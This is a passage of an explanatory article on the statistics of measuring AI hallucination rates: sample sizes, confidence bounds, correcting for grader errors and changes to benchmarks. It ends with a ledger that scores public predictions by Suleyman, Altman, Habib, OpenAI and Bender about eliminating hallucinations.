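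Step 5 matters because a company can keep the literal promise by making its assistant decline more questions. The table shows hypothetical results per 100 questions.

| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 60 |
| Wrong | 10 | 5 |
| Declined | 10 | 35 |
| Wrong answers over all questions | 10% | 5% |
| Wrong answers over attempted answers | 11.1% | 7.7% |

Errors fell by half as a share of all questions but by only 31% as a share of attempts, and users got 20 fewer correct answers.

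### How many questions a test needs

In a test of 50 questions, an assistant with a 10% error rate should make about five errors and one with a 5% rate two or three. Chance could easily hide that difference or reverse it. Testers usually accept a 5% risk of reporting a change when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). For error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of questions needed for each version is then roughly

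n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 10% to 5% this gives about 430. The table uses a slightly more exact version of the formula.

| Fall in the error rate | Questions per version |
|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 199 |
| 10% to 5% | 435 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,319 |
| 10% to 8% | 3,213 |

Detecting a drop in error rate from 2% to 1% takes nearly 12 times as many questions as detecting a drop from 20% to 10%, so progress becomes harder to measure as models improve.

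A test of 435 questions can show that the error rate fell, but not that it halved. If the measured rates were 10% and 5%, the true fall could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Confirming the size of the reduction requires a much larger set of questions.

Giving both versions the same questions and comparing them question by question makes a test more sensitive, because it removes the noise from differences in question difficulty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) bases its sample-size formula on such comparisons. If the January version also got wrong four of every five questions that the December version gets wrong, about 218 questions would be enough to detect the fall from 10% to 5%. Asking each question several times also helps if the answers vary. In an example from the paper, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from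 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

Repeating a question adds less evidence than asking a new one, because answers to the same question are not independent. Claims from the same reply are not independent either, so 435 claims from 30 long replies are weaker evidence than 435 claims from separate replies. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles a similar problem, several wordings of one question, by treating the whole question as the unit when it calculates uncertainty. It also cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. If so, a published margin of 3 points either way should be between 5 and 7.5 points.

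Part of that paper's method is to compare two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Someone tracking a fix can do the same by testing the January version twice in one week. If the two results differ by four points, a four-point improvement in December is weak evidence that the fix worked.

Testing many products can also produce false findings. Someone who tests ten assistants every quarter makes 40 comparisons a year, and at the 5% significance level about two would show a change by chance alone. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models, correcting for multiple comparisons, and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

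### What a test with no errors shows

If an assistant's true error rate is p, the chance that n independent checks find no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n. An assistant that makes no errors in 300 checks therefore probably has a true error rate below 1%, though not necessarily zero.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to tests for harmful outputs. If a model produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 0.57%. If a model produced a harmful output once in every 1,000 prompts, a test of 313 prompts would miss the problem 73% of the time.

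Pieces Technologies, the company that settled with Texas, had advertised a severe hallucination rate below one in 100,000. Confirming that rate would require checking about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors. At five minutes each, the checks would take one person 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. If there were one severe error, the company would need to check about 474,000 summaries in total to support the same claim.

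A model grader could read the summaries much faster than people, but at a rate this low, its own mistakes would far outnumber the severe errors. If it wrongly flagged 3% of good summaries, people would have to review about 9,000 false alarms. If it also missed one severe error in ten, the company would need about 333,000 summaries instead of 300,000. A company that hasn't checked on this scale can't know whether its rate is below one in 100,000.

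### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader's sensitivity is the share of false answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of true answers that it passes. When people have measured both, a formula from medical screening can correct the observed error rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders. For error rates it is

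true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 8% of answers, the corrected rate is

(0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.87 ≈ 5.7%

About 57 of every 1,000 answers are false. The grader catches about 52 of them and wrongly flags about 28 true ones, which adds up to the 80 it reports.

The precision of the corrected figure depends on the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose a tester grades 1,000 answers, and people have measured the grader on 100 true answers and 100 false ones. By Lee and colleagues' variance formula, the 5.7% has a margin of about 4 percentage points either way. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 true answers, because nearly all the answers in the test are true and a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate affects all of them. Measuring the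 grader on 500 true answers would reduce the margin to about 2.5 points.

The correction stops working when the observed rate is lower than the grader's false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. The classifier's specificity was 96.8%, which means a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Whenever it flagged fewer than 3.2% of pairs, the formula gave a negative rate and the researchers recorded zero. OpenAI reported errors in 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims, so its grader must have had a much lower false-alarm rate, because false alarms can't have made up more than 0.8% of claims. But without the exact false-alarm rate, an outsider can't tell how much of the 0.8% was real.

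Using one correction to compare two models requires another assumption, that the grader errs at the same rates on both models' answers. Lee and colleagues show that a tester can measure a grader's error rates on one set of answers and use them to correct results on another, as long as the grader's mistakes depend only on whether an answer is correct. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when they also depend on which model wrote the answer. He combined sensitivity and specificity into one number, J, by adding them and subtracting 1, so that a perfect grader scores 1 and a random one 0. On biology questions, the same grader scored 0.53 on answers from the model Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3. In one such comparison, using the same correction for both models made the more accurate one look less accurate, and the result appeared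 highly certain.

Having people check a sample of answers from each version costs more, but without it a tracker can't tell a better assistant from one whose mistakes the grading model is worse at catching. If the promise is a fixed threshold, such as "below 5%", *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes a suitable test that combines a small set of answers labelled by people with a large set graded by a model. The test sets the pass mark so that uncertainty about the grading model doesn't raise the risk of passing a system that should fail.

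### When the questions or the grader change

A tracker eventually has to replace some questions because the answers change, developers have seen them, or every model gets them right. The safest way to keep the series going is to run the same models on both the old set and the new one. Suppose the January assistant is wrong on 10% of the old questions and 16% of the new ones, and a later version is wrong on 12% of the new ones. The later version makes a quarter fewer errors on the new questions, but comparing its 12% with the January assistant's 10% on the old ones would suggest that it got worse.

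Converting the later result to the old scale is riskier. If the ratio between the error rates on the two sets stays the same, 12% on the new set corresponds to 7.5% on the old one. If the difference between them stays the same, it corresponds to 6%. Running several models on both sets shows which assumption fits better.

Artificial Analysis followed this approach when it shortened AA-Omniscience for version 1.1. According to its methodology page, it dropped questions that most leading models could already answer and removed the 600 it had published. It also corrected faulty questions and added new ones. It then showed models' net scores on both versions side by side. Most scores were lower on the new version, which Artificial Analysis attributed to the questions rather than to any decline in the models.

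During 2026, the best net score on the original question set rose from 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) to 44 (GPT-6 Astra). On the new set, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54. Because most models score lower on the new questions, the ten-point difference between Astra and Carbon probably understates the improvement.

Changing the grader can also change scores. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the graders for three of its tests and updated every model's published results. Scores on its overall index rose slightly, although the models had not changed. The largest increase was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, but the same update revised a fourth test, which may account for some of the change. Anyone who has saved a model's old replies can run them through the new grader to measure its effect directly.

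### Existing scorecards

On January 1, 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published forecasts with dates attached about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them publicly every year until 2050. In his eighth review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that the forecasts had held up well overall but had been a little too optimistic.

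He leaves the original wording and dates unchanged, adds his comments in a separate column, and marks each date as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic. He also has a category called "hemming and hawing" for technology that seems to have arrived but isn't what people promised. His example is driverless taxis that depend on remote staff. An assistant that passes an audit only because its maker patched the specific answers auditors had reported might belong in the same category.

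He often predicts that an event will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and these predictions count as correct however late it happens. He expects to mark two predictions about people on Mars as "not wrong" in 2032 and 2036, although he now considers them wildly optimistic. He gives no probabilities, and he judges his own forecasts. One of his newer predictions is that language models will need to explain which data led to their outputs to avoid "annoying/dangerous/stupid" deployments. It includes no measurable error rate.

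In mid-2026, Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* dropped his long tables from future reviews and declared seven outcomes before their dates had passed. Brooks also relaxed a criterion for his prediction that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 large US cities before 2028, and now counts services in which a remote operator can intervene. The change made his forecast easier to refute, so it wasn't self-serving, but he is no longer scoring his original claim.

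Metaculus avoids several of these problems by fixing the terms in advance and collecting probabilities from many people. But a "No", like the one on its question about whether OpenAI would cut hallucinations fivefold, doesn't show how close the company came or whether it succeeded later.

Claimer's *Public evidence library* collects claims with the evidence for and against them. Its entry on GPT-5.5 Instant lists OpenAI's 52.5% figure, with the objection that it comes from the company's own tests. The entry has no threshold, new measurement or verdict, so it can help someone begin step 1 but doesn't show whether the claim is true. A tracker of hallucination promises needs Brooks's patience, Metaculus's fixed terms and a test that someone keeps running.

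### A ledger of promises

Most of the 2023 and 2024 forecasts had no agreed test when they were made, so anyone scoring them now has to choose thresholds after seeing the results. Scoring each claim under two readings makes that choice visible. The ledger below uses the latest reasonable deadline for each claim.

| Claim and deadline | Measurements near the deadline | Measurements since | Lenient verdict | Strict verdict |
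|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman: "largely eliminated", end of 2025 | With search, GPT-5 Thinking failed on 4.9% of SimpleQA; Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 30.2% on HalluHard | Google's AI Overviews got 9% of SimpleQA wrong in February 2026 | Right | Wrong |
| Altman: "much, much better", June 2025 | o3 hallucinated twice as often as o1 about people; about a fifth of assistants' news answers had serious accuracy problems | OpenAI reported about one-sixth of o3's errors for GPT-5 Thinking, then further cuts in 2026 | Right | Wrong |
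| Habib: solved "within a year", April 2025 | o3 hallucinated 33% of the time about people | GPT-5 Thinking with search fell just below 5% on SimpleQA in August 2025 | About four months late | Wrong |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 Instant makes 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims, at release in May 2026 | OpenAI's internal test on high-stakes prompts | OpenAI reported lower error rates for later models, which don't test this claim | Supported by OpenAI's data | Open |
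| Bender: "This isn't fixable", no deadline | None possible | Errors remain in every kind of test, but are now rare on some short questions | Right so far | Wrong for some uses, unrefuted for others |

#### Suleyman

Both readings use the 20% threshold that Marcus attributed to Suleyman, as quoted by Crovitz. The lenient reading applies it to short factual questions answered with search, and the strict one to long answers in specialist fields.

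The forecast looks less accurate if "by 2025" means before the year began. In the BBC's test in December 2024, journalists found significant accuracy problems in 31% of answers. Anyone who thinks 20% is too high to count as "largely eliminated" would need a lower threshold, perhaps 5%, which GPT-5 Thinking barely met on one favourable test.

#### Altman

Altman's wording requires only a clear improvement over the models of June 2023, and Metaculus had already recorded a significant one by May 2024. That supports the lenient verdict, although "much, much better" suggests more than a single significant step. The strict reading requires the fivefold reduction from GPT-4 that Metaculus users were forecasting that same month, which didn't arrive in time.

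The EBU tested ChatGPT in May and June 2025, at Altman's deadline, but it didn't put the same questions to the 2023 version, so its results show that serious errors were still common but not how far they had fallen. Saved replies from 2023 would have made that comparison possible. Altman's other prediction, that people would no longer talk about the problem, was wrong.

#### Habib

Habib's forecast came true slightly late by a lenient standard, a failure rate below 5% on SimpleQA with search. A strict reading requires that leading models no longer state falsehoods with confidence, which was not true in April 2025 and still isn't.

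No measurement at the deadline could have counted against the weaker claim in Royle's headline, that the problem is "solvable", because a problem can remain solvable for decades without anyone solving it.

#### GPT-5.5 Instant

OpenAI described the improvement as a result of its own internal evaluations, and its published figures support that claim. The stricter reading is that the improvement would also appear if someone outside OpenAI tested both models on new high-stakes prompts.

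Such a test would be practical if errors were common. If the older model were wrong on 20% of claims, about 180 independent claims from each model would be enough to detect a 52.5% fall in the error rate. If it were wrong on 2%, the test would need about 2,070 from each. Confirming that the fall was close to 52.5%, rather than 30% or 70%, would take many more in either case. The company's claim should be treated as unresolved until someone has run such a test, because a company's own evidence neither independently confirms its claim nor disproves it.

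#### Bender

*Innovation* gives Bender some theoretical support if she meant that some errors will always remain. In its framework, any model that goes beyond its training data hallucinates at a rate roughly proportional to how often it does so, even with a very large training set. But that rate can still be low if the model rarely does.

No test could refute this version of her claim either. Even 300,000 checks without an error would not rule out an error rate of one in 100,000. The claim therefore deserves less credit for being right than a forecast that evidence could have proved wrong.

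Her remark about a mismatch with the proposed uses, which Fortune (2023) also quoted, can be checked separately for each use. For short factual questions with search, a user who accepts a 5% error rate can already find a model that meets it, so "not fixable" is wrong for that use. For medical advice without a doctor, the errors that Agnoli and colleagues found in Google's health summaries support her claim. But one product's failure can't show that the problem is permanent, so her claim about medicine has been neither proved nor refuted.
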